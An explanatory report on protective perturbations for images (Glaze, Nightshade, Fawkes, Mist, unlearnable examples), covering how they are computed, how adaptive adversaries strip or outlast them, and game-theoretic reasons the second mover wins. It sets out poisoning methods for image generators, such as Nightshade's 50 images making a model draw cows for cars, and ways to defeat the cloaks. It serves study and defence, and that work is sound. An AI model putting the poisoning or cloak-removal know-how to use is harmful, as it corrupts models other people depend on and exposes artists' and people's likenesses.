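# Why protective perturbations fail against adaptive adversaries, and what AI safety can learn from it

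## What protective perturbations are and who acts first

A protective perturbation is a small, usually invisible change that someone makes to an image, a recording or other data before publishing it, to stop machine-learning models from learning from the data or editing it in ways the publisher does not want. Most existing tools work on pictures. When the change hides a face or an artistic style, researchers also call it a cloak.

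An illustrator who lives on commissions has to show her work online to get them. She runs a new drawing through Glaze, a free program by computer scientists in Chicago. The cloak it adds leaves the drawing looking almost exactly as before, and takes a little over a minute to compute on a good graphics card or about seven on an ordinary processor (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023, *Glaze*). She posts the cloaked version and keeps the original. A stranger who likes her style saves this drawing and about twenty others and trains an image generator on them in under twenty minutes, but the pictures it produces are in a different style from hers.

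The cloak has worked so far, but the stranger still has the twenty drawings. If a better generator appears next year, or somebody publishes a way to strip the cloak, he can try again with the same files. The illustrator can install a newer version of Glaze, apply the new cloak to her originals and replace the pictures on her site, but his copies will keep the old cloak. Version 2.2 is now available, and version 2.1 included changes to resist a new attack, according to the University of Chicago's *Glaze* home page. The University of Chicago team warns artists that Glaze is "not a permanent solution" and that a future algorithm may expose art they have already protected.

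Copying of this sort happens in bulk. Nanda (2026), in *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats*, reported that in August 2026 a man nicknamed Heft took more than 12 million images from Cara, an artists' platform with 1.5 million registered users, although Cara uses "NoAI" tags to ask scrapers not to take its images. He later apologised and deleted the set. Two more scrapes followed within nine days of the first. According to 林 (2026), in *作品進AI資料集後，創作者怎麼找*, the second gathered about nine million links to images, and the third some 123,000 images along with users' names, locations and posts. An artist can replace the picture at a linked address with a cloaked version, which later downloaders will then receive, but cannot change a file that has already been copied.

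AI safety researchers have a direct interest in these tools because a photo that resists editing is harder to turn into a fake or an abusive picture. *BlurGuard* (2025), a paper on blocking edits, claims this benefit. The illustrator is also in a similar position to a developer who publishes a model with built-in safeguards and cannot recall the files afterwards.

### The machine learning involved

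A model has many adjustable values, called weights. Training means running examples through the model and adjusting the weights to reduce its error. Training from scratch is expensive. Shan and colleagues put the cost at around $600,000 for Stable Diffusion, the open image generator that most style mimics use. Fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a small set of new examples, is cheap. The stranger's twenty minutes is the time a fine-tuning run takes on a low-end consumer graphics card.

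Many image systems start with a feature extractor, a trained network that turns a picture into a list of numbers (its features) so that pictures alike in the relevant respect get similar lists. Face recognition depends on this. The operator keeps a gallery of photos with known names and computes the features of each. Given a new photo, say from a surveillance camera, the system finds the gallery photos with the closest features and returns their names. *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley et al., 2021) calls the new photo the probe image.

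Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model with three parts. An encoder compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers, called the latent representation. During training, developers add increasing amounts of random noise to this array, and a denoiser learns to predict the noise, so that subtracting the prediction gives a cleaner version. A decoder turns the array back into a picture. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, removes noise over many steps guided by a text prompt, and decodes the result. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) explains that to edit an existing image, the model starts from that image's latent representation instead. Anything that makes the encoder produce a wrong representation therefore spoils the later steps too.

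An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a neural network's output. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective uses, that networks rely on weak statistical patterns that human perception discards, and that a decade of new architectures has not removed this weakness. Security researchers spent that decade treating it as a threat, but protective perturbations use it against models that people do not want processing their pictures.

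Computing a perturbation requires a model. The illustrator cannot inspect the stranger's model, so her software uses a surrogate model, typically a public one, in the hope that the perturbation will transfer, meaning that it will also work on other models. Some perturbations transfer better than others. When Cherepanova and colleagues computed face cloaks on a single recognition network, that network placed the right person among its 50 closest matches only 0.4% of the time, but another network they tested did so 53% of the time. When they computed cloaks on four surrogates together, the rate was at most 5.5% on each of the eight networks tested, including those four.

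The perturbation budget limits how far the data may change. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses a budget of 8/255, so each colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, may move by at most 8 steps. Salman and colleagues allow 16. Glaze instead caps a score that estimates how different two pictures look to a person. A larger budget gives the software more room to disrupt a model but leaves more visible marks, and artists are particular about these. Over 92% of the artists the Glaze team surveyed found the changes small enough not to disrupt the value of their art, though the marks show more on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, according to the University of Chicago page.

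### The tools, by purpose

The approach became popular with face cloaks. Fawkes, from the same Chicago laboratory that later built Glaze, came out in July 2020. Its user cloaks her photos before posting them, so that a recognition model trained on them associates her name with the wrong features. When the model later receives an unaltered photo of her, it identifies her as somebody else. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) was aimed at companies such as Clearview AI, which had collected more than three billion online photos. LowKey followed in January 2021 as a public website. It targets the gallery search described above, and moves the features of the posted photos so far that probe images no longer match them. Fawkes had passed 500,000 downloads by April 2021, according to its makers, whose figure is cited in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit,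 Hong and colleagues, 2021).

Style cloaks grew out of this work. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* recounts that the artist Kim Van Deun found Fawkes while looking for ways to protect photos of herself, and wrote to its makers to ask whether it could also protect her art. Fawkes could not do this as it stood. A face recogniser's features mainly record identity, but an image generator has to keep enough information to rebuild the whole picture, and a face cloak uses its perturbation budget to shift all of that information, including objects, positions and colours. Glaze, which the Fawkes team released in March 2023, concentrates the change on style. A model may process a cloaked realist charcoal portrait as if it were an abstract painting, and a generator fine-tuned on a set of such portraits produces images closer to that abstract style. An invitation-only web version followed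 in August 2023, because many artists work on phones and tablets and few own a powerful graphics card.

Mist, another tool against style mimicry, also disrupts fine-tuning on a single artist's works. DreamBooth uses the same kind of fine-tuning to teach an image generator what a particular person looks like from a few photos. *Anti-DreamBooth* (Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) aims to protect people's likenesses by disrupting this process and spoiling the resulting fakes.

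Nightshade, introduced in October 2023, is more aggressive. It is designed to damage a general-purpose model for all of its users if the developer trains on the perturbed pictures. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found that 50 optimised images had a high probability of making a version of Stable Diffusion draw a cow whenever a prompt mentioned a car. So few images can be enough because only a small share of even a large training set relates to any one subject. In a popular collection of 600 million captioned images, over 92% of the concepts each appear with less than 0.04% of the images. The team proposes the tool as a deterrent to scrapers who ignore opt-out requests.

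Artists took to it quickly. The Week's *Nightshade* reports more than 250,000 downloads in five days. By June 2025, Glaze and Nightshade together had been downloaded almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025), or more than 8.8 million times, according to TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025). It's hard to infer from downloads how many people use the tools, let alone how many pictures online carry a cloak.

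Unlearnable examples are meant to make a dataset useless for training. Huang and colleagues add noise that brings the model's error on each training item close to zero from the start, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. A common network trained normally on it classified 94.8% of clean test pictures correctly, compared with 19.9% after training on the perturbed version.

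The remaining family blocks edits, which require no training because the picture goes straight into a finished model. PhotoGuard, released by Salman and colleagues in February 2023, perturbs a photo so that an attempt to turn two men watching tennis into a wedding couple, for example, yields an unrealistic image. *MIRAGE* (2026) targets a commercial editing service's moderation filter instead of the generator. It perturbs the photo so that the filter misclassifies it as forbidden content and refuses the request, whatever the prompt. It succeeded more than 88% of the time against several closed services.

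### Attackers, defenders, protectors

The terms "attacker" and "defender" refer to different parties in different papers. Some papers call a person who cloaks her own photos the attacker, because the mathematics comes from research on attacking models. Others call her the defender because she wants privacy.

| Work | The person who perturbs | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues on Fawkes | attacker | target, tracker |
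| Cherepanova and colleagues on LowKey | attacker | defender |
| Radiya-Dixit and colleagues on both | attacker | defender |
| Shan and colleagues on Nightshade | attacker | model trainer |
| Huang and colleagues on unlearnable examples | defender | unauthorised models |
| Le and colleagues on Anti-DreamBooth | defender | attacker, adversary |
| Zhang and colleagues in their survey | protector | adversary |

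Radiya-Dixit and colleagues follow the convention of their field and note that their "defender" is the one trying to breach the user's privacy. Salman and colleagues propose that the companies that build image generators should also supply the perturbations, which would make those companies "attackers" of their own products under the same convention.

From here on, this report uses the survey's terms, "protector" and "adversary", which are the clearest, even where a paper under discussion defines them differently. The protector perturbs and publishes the data, and the adversary tries to use it against the protector's wishes.

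### What each side knows and can change

The protector has her original pictures, a laptop and a public feature extractor to use as a surrogate. She doesn't know which model the adversary will use, or when. She will probably never learn whether the cloak worked, because, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out, she is unlikely to have access to the adversary's model.

Her control is limited even before publication. Friends, employers and newspapers post uncloaked photos of her, which Shan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of Fawkes, and an established artist already has years of unprotected work online. A single unprotected copy of a picture can be enough to defeat protection against edits, because the adversary can edit that copy instead, as *BlurGuard* notes. After publication, she can change only what she has not yet released. Huang and colleagues assume this explicitly, stating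 that the owner cannot modify the data further once the unlearnable version exists.

The adversary has copies of the published files but not the originals. In the face-recognition case, he usually also knows whom the files show. He may be a hobbyist with one graphics card or a company with thousands. He can compress, resize, clean or otherwise alter the copies, choose the model and the training method, and wait for a better model to come out before he starts.

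He can also study the tool. A program meant for hundreds of thousands of ordinary users has to be public, so he can run pictures through it and compare them before and after. The Fawkes team published its code. The Glaze team keeps its code closed to make tailored attacks harder, but anyone who can run the program can still collect before-and-after pairs. An adversary who picks his method after studying the defence is called adaptive. An oblivious adversary doesn't know about any cloak and uses whatever models are current. Both teams considered adversaries who knew about their tools and tested a number of countermeasures, but only those they could think of and run before release.

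The protector of a published picture has to move first because she publishes it, not because she relies on adversarial examples. Someone who walks past a camera in glasses printed to confuse a face recogniser exploits the same weakness, but the operator has already committed to a model, and the wearer can try different glasses tomorrow. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also observe that the order of moves is reversed in evasion generally.

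## How the perturbations are computed

To compute a perturbation, software holds the surrogate model's weights fixed and adjusts the picture, which is the reverse of training. It calculates a score called a loss, such as the surrogate's error on the picture, and works out whether raising or lowering each colour value slightly would move the loss in the desired direction. It then changes all the values a little and repeats. In projected gradient descent, the most common version, the software also pulls back any value that has left the perturbation budget. *Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023) uses 100 steps of up to 1/255 each within a total budget of 17/255.

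The tools differ mainly in the loss they use and in whether the surrogate stays fixed. In the formulas below, x is the original picture, δ is the change, and x + δ is the version the protector publishes.

### Moving features towards a target

Fawkes takes in a person's photos, a feature extractor Φ and a limit ρ on visible change. It first looks for somebody who is unlike her. From a public dataset it draws a number of people at random, averages the features of each, and picks the person whose average lies farthest from her photos. It then pairs each of her photos with a photo t of that person and solves

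minimise over δ: distance between Φ(x + δ) and Φ(t), subject to visible change < ρ

The limit is 0.007 on DSSIM, a measure of perceived difference. Fawkes enforces it by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the change exceeds the limit, rather than by clipping the picture. The output is a set of photos that look like her but have features close to the other person's.

Shan and colleagues give two reasons for moving her features toward a target instead of as far as possible from where they were. A target makes the search faster, and it prevents extreme feature values that a company could easily flag as abnormal. Because each photo has its own partner, the added pattern varies from photo to photo, which makes it harder to find and subtract.

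A recogniser trained on these photos misidentifies her in unaltered ones because their features are still close to her own, and the nearest named faces in feature space now belong to other people. This depends on the recogniser including enough other people. In tests, protection succeeded 68% of the time with two people in the recogniser and over 99% of the time with more than six.

Glaze solves the same problem with a different kind of target. An artist's style has no agreed mathematical definition, so nobody can specify which features the software should move. Glaze instead uses style transfer, which repaints a picture in another style while keeping its subject and layout. For the illustrator's drawing, the procedure is as follows.

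1. Glaze compares the average features of her work with those of candidate styles, 1,119 of them in the original experiments. It picks one at random from those whose distance from her style falls between the 50th and 75th percentiles. A closer style might make no visible difference to what a mimic's model produces.
2. Stable Diffusion repaints her drawing in the chosen style, say as an oil painting by Van Gogh.
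3. Over 500 steps, Glaze adjusts the original drawing so that its features approach those of the repainted copy. The cap on visible difference is 0.05 on a score called LPIPS.

The artist publishes the adjusted original and keeps the repainted copy private. Because the two pictures have the same content, their features differ mostly in style, so style is mostly what the optimisation changes. The adjusted picture's features don't have to match the repainted copy's exactly. A face recogniser outputs a single name, which a small shift may leave unchanged, but any shift in what an image generator learns alters its output somewhat. Shan and colleagues expected even a partial shift to produce an awkward blend of two styles that would be useless to a mimic.

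Nightshade applies this optimisation to captioned pictures. To make a generator draw cats when users ask for dogs, the software collects real dog photos with captions that are clearly about dogs. It then has an open generator produce many images from the prompt "a photo of a cat", and perturbs each dog photo until its features match those of one of these images, within an LPIPS limit of 0.07. The perturbed photo still looks like a dog to a person and matches its caption, so a human moderator has no reason to remove it. But a model that trains on it learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

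Generated cats work better than photographs of real ones because they are more typical. Ordinary training pictures vary widely, so the weight changes they cause partly cancel out, while the changes from pictures that all point towards the same standard cat add up. Shan and colleagues compared Nightshade with putting dog captions on pictures of cats. Corrupting three pretrained generators with false captions took 750 pictures for a success rate of 85%, where success means that the model draws something other than what the prompt asks for. With Nightshade, about 100 pictures were enough, and 50 already had an effect 70–80% of the time. An automatic check of captions against pictures also caught 89% of the mislabelled items in the false-caption attack.

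These numbers depend on how much clean data the model sees. The three pretrained generators were learning from 100,000 new clean pictures, a tiny fraction of their original training data. For another model, trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed for a 90% success rate grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures on related subjects, and averaged 2% of it. About 0.1% of the captions in the 600-million-image collection mentioned earlier refer to dogs. At the same ratio, an attack on a model trained from scratch on that collection would need at least 12,000 poisoned pictures of dogs.

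### Disrupting the encoder or the denoiser

Mist and Anti-DreamBooth interfere with fine-tuning through the encoder or the denoiser of a latent diffusion model. One way is to make the encoder E produce the wrong representation:

minimise over δ: distance between E(x + δ) and E(t)

Here t is any picture the protector chooses. In Liang and Wu's tests, a plain black target was the least effective. High-contrast pictures worked better, and repetitive ones held up better when the adversary cropped the protected image. Mist's default target is a dense pattern made of the word "Mist".

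The alternative is to raise the denoiser's training error. The protector looks for a change that makes the denoiser D as wrong as possible about the noise n added to the compressed picture:

maximise over δ: average squared difference between n and D(x + δ with n added)

The software draws a new random noise level at each step and averages over many draws. Optimising against the finished image would mean tracing each pixel's effect through every denoising step, which Le and colleagues consider impossible in practice.

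Mist can use either loss, or a weighted combination of the two. Which works best depends on what the adversary changes during training. Raising the denoiser's error worked best against textual inversion, which teaches a generator a new style by learning only a new "word" for it and leaves the model's weights unchanged. DreamBooth changes the denoiser's weights, so the denoiser can adapt to the perturbed pictures. Liang and Wu measured the share of generated paintings that fell within the range of the Van Gogh originals. For DreamBooth, this was 88% without protection, 38% with the denoiser loss and 26% with the encoder loss. They attribute the encoder loss's advantage partly to the fact that fine-tuning normally leaves the encoder unchanged, since retraining it would disturb everything the denoiser has learned. An attack on the encoder therefore depends on a common practice that people who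 fine-tune models could change.

Anti-DreamBooth uses the denoiser loss anyway and is designed to account for the adversary's fine-tuning. This is difficult because the protector wants to disrupt a model that doesn't exist yet and whose weights will depend on the photos she is about to publish. Computing the perturbation against a frozen surrogate fine-tuned on clean photos of her is simple, but that surrogate may be quite unlike the adversary's model, which will have trained on perturbed photos. Anti-DreamBooth therefore alternates between perturbing the photos and simulating the adversary's fine-tuning. Each round has four steps.

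1. Copy the current surrogate.
2. Fine-tune the copy briefly on a separate set of clean photos of the same person.
3. Adjust the photos that she wants to publish so that the copy's denoising error on them rises.
4. Discard the copy, fine-tune the real surrogate on the adjusted photos, and start the next round from there.

The surrogate therefore trains on each version of the perturbation, as the adversary's model will, so the next version has to work on a model that has already trained on the previous one.

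The alternating method's gain over a frozen surrogate was modest. On one set of faces, a detector found no face in 7% of the images DreamBooth generated after training on unprotected photos, compared with 56% when the photos were protected using a frozen surrogate and 63% using the alternating method. On another set, the frozen surrogate did slightly better, at 34% against 31%. Le and colleagues also tried pulling the model's output towards a fixed target picture, as Fawkes and Glaze do with features, but this gave almost no protection.

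The simulation also covers only an adversary who fine-tunes on the published pictures with a method like DreamBooth and doesn't clean them first.

### Giving the model a shortcut

For unlearnable examples, Huang and colleagues state the objective as two nested minimisations:

minimise over θ: average of [ minimise over δ: L(f(x + δ), y) ], subject to |δ| ≤ 8/255

Here f is the surrogate classifier, θ its weights, y the correct label of picture x, and L the classifier's error. Both parts of this objective lower the error, whereas ordinary attacks on classifiers look for noise that raises it. The software trains the surrogate on 10 small batches of perturbed pictures, then adjusts the noise on every picture in the dataset, taking 20 steps per picture, to reduce the error further. It repeats this until the surrogate is wrong on fewer than 1% of the perturbed pictures. The surrogate gets little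 training between adjustments, so most of the improvement has to come from the noise.

The noise can differ for each picture or be the same for a whole category. A standard network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures fell to 16.4% with the same noise for a whole category and to 19.9% with separate noise for each picture.

A small calculation shows how an invisible pattern can have such an effect. Suppose a dataset contains pictures of birds and ships, with colour values from 0 to 1. The protector picks 100 pixels and a pattern of brighter and darker spots across them. She adds the pattern to every bird picture and its reverse to every ship picture, which changes each of those pixels by 0.031, or about 8/255. Each pixel also varies from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 0.1, about three times the shift, so guessing the category from a single pixel is right only about 62% of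 the time.

A model can do much better by combining all 100 pixels, adding those the pattern brightens and subtracting those it darkens. The shifts then add up to 100 × 0.031 = 3.1 for birds and −3.1 for ships. If the pixels vary independently, their natural variation partly cancels, and its standard deviation grows only to √100 × 0.1 = 1.0. The total therefore has the wrong sign only when the variation outweighs a shift of 3.1 standard deviations, which happens for about 0.1% of pictures.

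A weighted sum is about the simplest thing a neural network can compute. Once the network has learned this one, its training error is close to zero, and further training does little to teach it what a bird looks like. Clean test pictures don't contain the pattern, so the sum doesn't help classify them, and the network has learned little else it can use. Real pixels are less favourable to the protector than those in the example, because neighbouring ones tend to vary together and cancel less. But a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values for the protector to use instead of 100.

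The calculation applies to noise shared by all pictures in a category. When each picture has its own noise, Huang and colleagues see no direct link between noise and label. Their explanation is that a network learns mostly from pictures it gets wrong, so it learns little from pictures on which its error is already near zero.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, went the opposite way and maximised the error:

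maximise over δ: sum of L(F(x + δ; θ*), y), subject to |δ| ≤ 8/255

The surrogate F is already trained on clean data, and its weights θ* stay fixed. This makes the computation simpler because it needs no alternating steps, but the protector must first have a model trained on clean data. Huang's noise reduced a network's accuracy to 19.9%, while this noise reduced the same network's accuracy to 6.25%, which is worse than guessing among ten categories.

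A model can do worse than chance only if it has learned something false. Noise that makes the surrogate classify a dog as a cat contains features that networks use to recognise cats. The published picture is still labelled "dog", so a new model trained on it learns to associate cat features with that label and later classifies clean pictures of cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues checked this by training a model on the same perturbed pictures with the surrogate's wrong labels in place of the true ones. Accuracy on clean pictures rose from 6.25% with the true labels to 75.69% with the surrogate's. The perturbed pictures evidently contained plenty of usable information, but it did not match their original labels.

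Huang and colleagues had also tried adding error-maximising noise to individual pictures and reported that networks still learned well. One possible reason for the conflicting results is that Huang and colleagues optimised their noise for 20 steps, while Fowl and colleagues used 250.

Both kinds of noise need to cover nearly all of the training data to spoil a model. When Huang and colleagues perturbed 80% of CIFAR-10 and left the rest clean, the network still reached about 87% accuracy. It reached 84% when trained on the clean 20% alone, so the perturbed pictures added little but did not stop the model from learning from the clean ones.

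### What the designs take for granted

All of these methods need a surrogate that resembles the adversary's model. Fawkes first assumes that the user and the company have the same feature extractor, because few large face-recognition models were public at the time. Glaze assumes that most mimics used Stable Diffusion. In their main setting, Le and colleagues assume that the protector also knows the adversary's training prompt, including the made-up word "sks" that stands for the person's name.

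Small departures from the expected processing can weaken a perturbation's effect. When the adversary in Le and colleagues' tests replaced "sks" with "t@t", the share of generated images without a detectable face fell from 63% to 34%, although the faces that did appear still looked little like the person.

When the models differ, the protector depends on the perturbation transferring from one to the other. Fawkes cloaks computed on an ordinary surrogate moved features only slightly on another network. The team then made the surrogate more robust with adversarial training, which means training a model on perturbed inputs so that small changes affect it less. A cloak that can still move the features of such a model tends to work on others too. The team uploaded 50 cloaked photos of one of its own members to three commercial services and tested each service with 32 clean photos. Ordinary cloaks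 prevented recognition 100% of the time on Microsoft's service, 34% on Amazon's and never on Face++, while cloaks from the more robust surrogate achieved 100% on all three. The claim of complete protection against leading services was based on this test of one person's photos.

Perturbations from the other tools also appeared to transfer well. Glaze kept a success rate above 90% when artist and mimic used different feature extractors, and Nightshade's ranged from 72% to 90% across pairs of different models. But the designers could only test models that existed at the time. Le and colleagues, for instance, computed perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested them on 2.0 and 2.1, which belong to the same family.

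The designers also had to assume that the adversary would try nothing beyond the countermeasures they had tested, which gave these results:

| Work | What the adversary tries | Result reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues on Fawkes | Blur the training photos | Protection stays above 98% |
| Shan and colleagues on Fawkes | Use a much more robust recogniser | Protection falls to 64%, or 100% with a more visible cloak |
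| Shan and colleagues on Glaze | Add noise to the art or compress it | Success rate above 87% |
| Shan and colleagues on Glaze | Do the same, then denoise or upscale the generated images | Success rate above 85% |
| Shan and colleagues on Glaze | Retrain the feature extractor on cloaked art | Success rate above 88% |
| Liang and Wu | Crop and enlarge the pictures before DreamBooth | 72% of outputs resemble the originals, against 88% without protection |
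| Le and colleagues | Compress the photos to JPEG quality 70 | No detectable face in 19% of outputs, down from 63% |
| Shan and colleagues on Nightshade | Discard pictures with unusually high error | Success falls by less than 5% |
| Huang and colleagues | Blend pairs of training pictures | Accuracy rises from 20% to 59% |
| Huang and colleagues | Use adversarial training | Accuracy rises to 85% |
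| Fowl and colleagues | Use adversarial training | Accuracy rises to 83% |

Some designers drew stronger conclusions than their results supported. Liang and Wu used sample images to argue that Mist was the only method they compared that still worked after cropping and resizing, but by their own measure most of its protection against DreamBooth was gone. Le and colleagues wrote that blurring and JPEG compression slightly weakened their protection and that the generated images remained poor, but ordinary compression made a face detectable again in most of those images. The two teams working on unlearnable data were more candid about adversarial training, and objected mainly that it takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy even on clean data.

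Glaze had the most convincing numbers, because they came from artists. Shan and colleagues showed each participant four imitations next to four originals and asked how well the protection had worked. The success rate, meaning the share who answered "successful" or "very successful", was under 5% without Glaze and about 93% with it. However, artists also counted the protection as successful when the imitation was simply bad. A model trained on noisy pictures learns to produce noisy pictures, so an adversary who adds noise and cleans it up poorly gets bad imitations whether or not the cloak has survived. The 85% figure therefore reflects the cleaning tools the team tried as much as the cloak.

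In the three months after Glaze's release, several groups tried to defeat it, one by repeatedly smoothing the pixels. The Glaze team tested the two most serious attempts, found that the protection held, and wrote that it had not yet seen a successful attack. Others later broke Glaze, as they did face cloaks and unlearnable examples.

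## Why the party that acts second has the advantage

The protector commits to a perturbation before the adversary chooses a method, which explains all of these breaks regardless of how each tool works. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues formalized this argument for face cloaks in 2021. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando et al., 2024) extended it to style cloaks, which have to withstand any fine-tuning technique, including one that a forger picks after seeing the cloaked pictures.

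### One round and many rounds

Security researchers often describe a contest as a game, with rules about who moves when, what each side knows and what counts as winning. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that papers on adversarial examples rarely specified who goes first or whether the game repeats, although this can decide the result. In their example, software that detects adversarial examples can work well if the person making them has to go first, because any fixed method produces inputs with a statistical pattern, which the other side can learn by training on samples. If that person goes second, she can tailor her inputs to the detector, and many published detectors failed in this way.

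The standard game for cloaked training data has one round. The protector releases photos of herself that she has perturbed but that still look close enough to the originals, and the adversary trains a model on them. She wins if the model misidentifies her in an unaltered photo. Most tests by the designers of cloaking tools had roughly this form.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues objected that people keep posting photos and companies keep collecting them. Their dynamic game therefore runs over many rounds. In each round, the protector perturbs new photos and the adversary adds them to his collection. He may train on everything he has collected so far. Both sides may change their methods between rounds, but the protector cannot change photos from earlier rounds.

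That restriction allows what the team calls a retroactive defence. The "defender" here is the adversary. Suppose a woman posts photos with version 1 of a cloak for three years and then switches to a much better version 2. A year later the adversary finds a training method that defeats version 1 but not version 2. He can train on the older photos and ignore the newer ones, however good version 2 is. The strategy works because faces change slowly enough that a model trained on pictures of somebody at 20 can still recognise her at 30. An artist whose style shifts over the years is presumably a little better off, since a model trained on her old drawings learns only her old style.

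This is why Radiya-Dixit and colleagues deny that cloaks and recognition models are in an arms race. Spam is closer to one, because filter makers update a filter when spammers get past it, and the spammers then have to write new messages. A better cloak protects only pictures that nobody has copied yet, so an adversary can still use a better training method on every picture it already holds.

Wenger, Shan and colleagues, some of whom built Fawkes, accept much of this in *SoK: Anti-Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), a survey of tools against face recognition. They wrote that a company with a protected photo can try to break the protection as often as it likes. Taking a year instead of a month makes no difference, because a modern recogniser needs only one clean picture to identify a person.

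The party that acts second may defeat the protection without knowing it is there. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* that someone may open a protected picture in an editor built on a different model from the protector's surrogate model. The editor's ordinary processing may then remove the perturbation.

### What committing costs

An example with invented numbers shows how much the order of moves can matter. The protector chooses between two cloaks, and the adversary chooses between two training methods. Each entry gives the chance that the protection holds.

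| | Training method 1 | Training method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloak A | 90% | 10% |
| Cloak B | 20% | 80% |

If the protector commits first and the adversary sees her choice, he answers cloak A with method 2, which leaves her 10%, and cloak B with method 1, which leaves her 20%. Her best guarantee is therefore 20%. If he had to commit first, she would answer method 1 with cloak A and method 2 with cloak B, and would get at least 80%. In symbols, with P(c, m) for the protection that cloak c gives against method m:

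max over c of [ min over m of P(c, m) ] ≤ min over m of [ max over c of P(c, m) ]

The left side is what the protector can secure by moving first, here 20%, and the right side is what she can secure by moving second, here 80%. The inequality holds for any table of numbers. For any cloak and any method, the cloak's worst result is no higher than its result against that method, which is no higher than the best result any cloak achieves against that method. Since this is true for every cloak and every method, the left side can't exceed the right. *Minimax theorems*, a set of University of Michigan course notes, describes going second as an advantage for both players. The two sides can also be equal, in which case the order makes no difference.

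The protector can close the gap in this example by choosing at random and keeping the outcome secret. If she uses cloak A with probability 3/7 and cloak B with probability 4/7, her protection against method 1 is 3/7 × 90% + 4/7 × 20% = 50%, and against method 2 it is 3/7 × 10% + 4/7 × 80% = 50%. Even an adversary who knows these odds cannot reduce her protection below 50%.

But if he can tell from the file which cloak she used, he picks the right method each time, and the same mixture yields only 3/7 × 10% + 4/7 × 20%, or about 16%. That is worse than always using cloak B. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) distinguishes in general between committing to a set of odds and drawing at random, then letting the other player see the result. Publishing a cloaked picture is the second case, because the file contains the result of the draw.

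How easily an adversary can detect a cloak probably depends on the tool. In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, a 2025 analysis of Glaze and Nightshade, a trained detector flagged 93.8% of Nightshade pictures and 50% of Glaze pictures. The adversary may not need a detector, because with the file on his disk he can try method 1, check the result, and then try method 2. If the two attempts succeed or fail independently, cloak A survives both 9% of the time and cloak B 16%, so the mixture protects only 13% of pictures.

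Research on adversarial examples has produced more encouraging results about randomness. *Randomization matters* (2020) proves that a randomised classifier can do better in the worst case than any deterministic one, and *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that the gap between moving first and moving second vanishes when both sides randomise. In both papers the defender is the model's owner, who can make a new random choice for each input. Someone protecting a picture can't do this, because they choose the perturbation once and the adversary then has the picture permanently.

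### What time adds

Each new training method adds a column to the table. It can lower a cloak's worst result but cannot raise it, because the adversary can ignore a method that works badly. Suppose method 3 leaves cloak A at 30% and cloak B at 15%. The best guarantee from a single cloak falls from 20% to 15%, and the guarantee from the secret mixture falls from 50% to about 21%. The protector could get back to about 26% by changing the odds to roughly three parts A to one part B, but only for pictures she has yet to publish. Inventing a new cloak adds a row, which can raise her guarantee, but again only for unpublished pictures.

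A yearly risk of a break accumulates in a similar way. If a cloak has a 20% chance of being broken each year, its chance of surviving ten years is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. It has about a 50% chance of failing within three years. For a 90% chance of lasting the decade, the yearly risk would have to be about 1%. Updating the tool does not reduce the risk to pictures already posted, and for faces it can add a second risk. If a woman has photos online under two cloaks, the adversary needs to break only one of them. If each has an independent 20% yearly risk, the chance that both survive ten years is about 1%.

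The 20% is an illustration, and nobody has measured such a rate. It would be unlikely to stay constant, because it would depend on how much attention a tool attracts and how quickly image models improve. Hönig and colleagues got around some cloaks using only standard processing techniques that existed when the tools came out, and concluded that even unskilled forgers could have done the same from the start.

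### Four conditions that people run together

Explanations of why cloaks fail tend to mention four factors together: the protector cannot take the picture back, the adversary knows the tool, the protector never learns what happened, and the adversary has more money. Each factor has a different effect, and other security problems involve only some of them.

The adversary benefits from waiting because the protector cannot change the files he has already copied. This is true even if he has no budget and has never heard of cloaks, and even if she receives a full report on every model he trains. He can still rerun his old files through each new public model, and she cannot stop him. If she could replace his copies, a break would expose her only until the next update.

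An adversary who knows the defence breaks it sooner. In the table, an adversary who picks his method by tossing a coin faces 50% protection from either cloak. If he knows that the protector uses cloak B, he can reduce this to 20%. Some designers have relied on the adversary not knowing which tool the protector used. *ConfounderGAN* (2022), which introduces a tool for making images unlearnable, argues that data owners usually do not reveal their tool, so a model trainer cannot tailor his response to it. It also concedes that a good tool should satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Secrecy about the tool gives no protection against an adversary who does not tailor his response to it. Zhao and colleagues, for example, trained their cleaning tools on public, unprotected images, without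 using any knowledge of the cloaks.

A well-informed adversary does not necessarily win if the defender can change her defence. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) models a company that spreads a fixed security budget over the weak points of its network. In each round the attacker sees the whole allocation and then chooses a route. The company observes the route and moves some of its budget there. Although the company starts out knowing none of its vulnerabilities, over enough rounds the attacker's average profit falls to roughly what he would have made against the best fixed defence. The proof assumes that the company can survive individual attacks, can reallocate its budget freely and sees each attack after it happens. The paper adds that the approach is unsuitable for catastrophic attacks because there is no "next round" in which the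 defender can use what she has learned.

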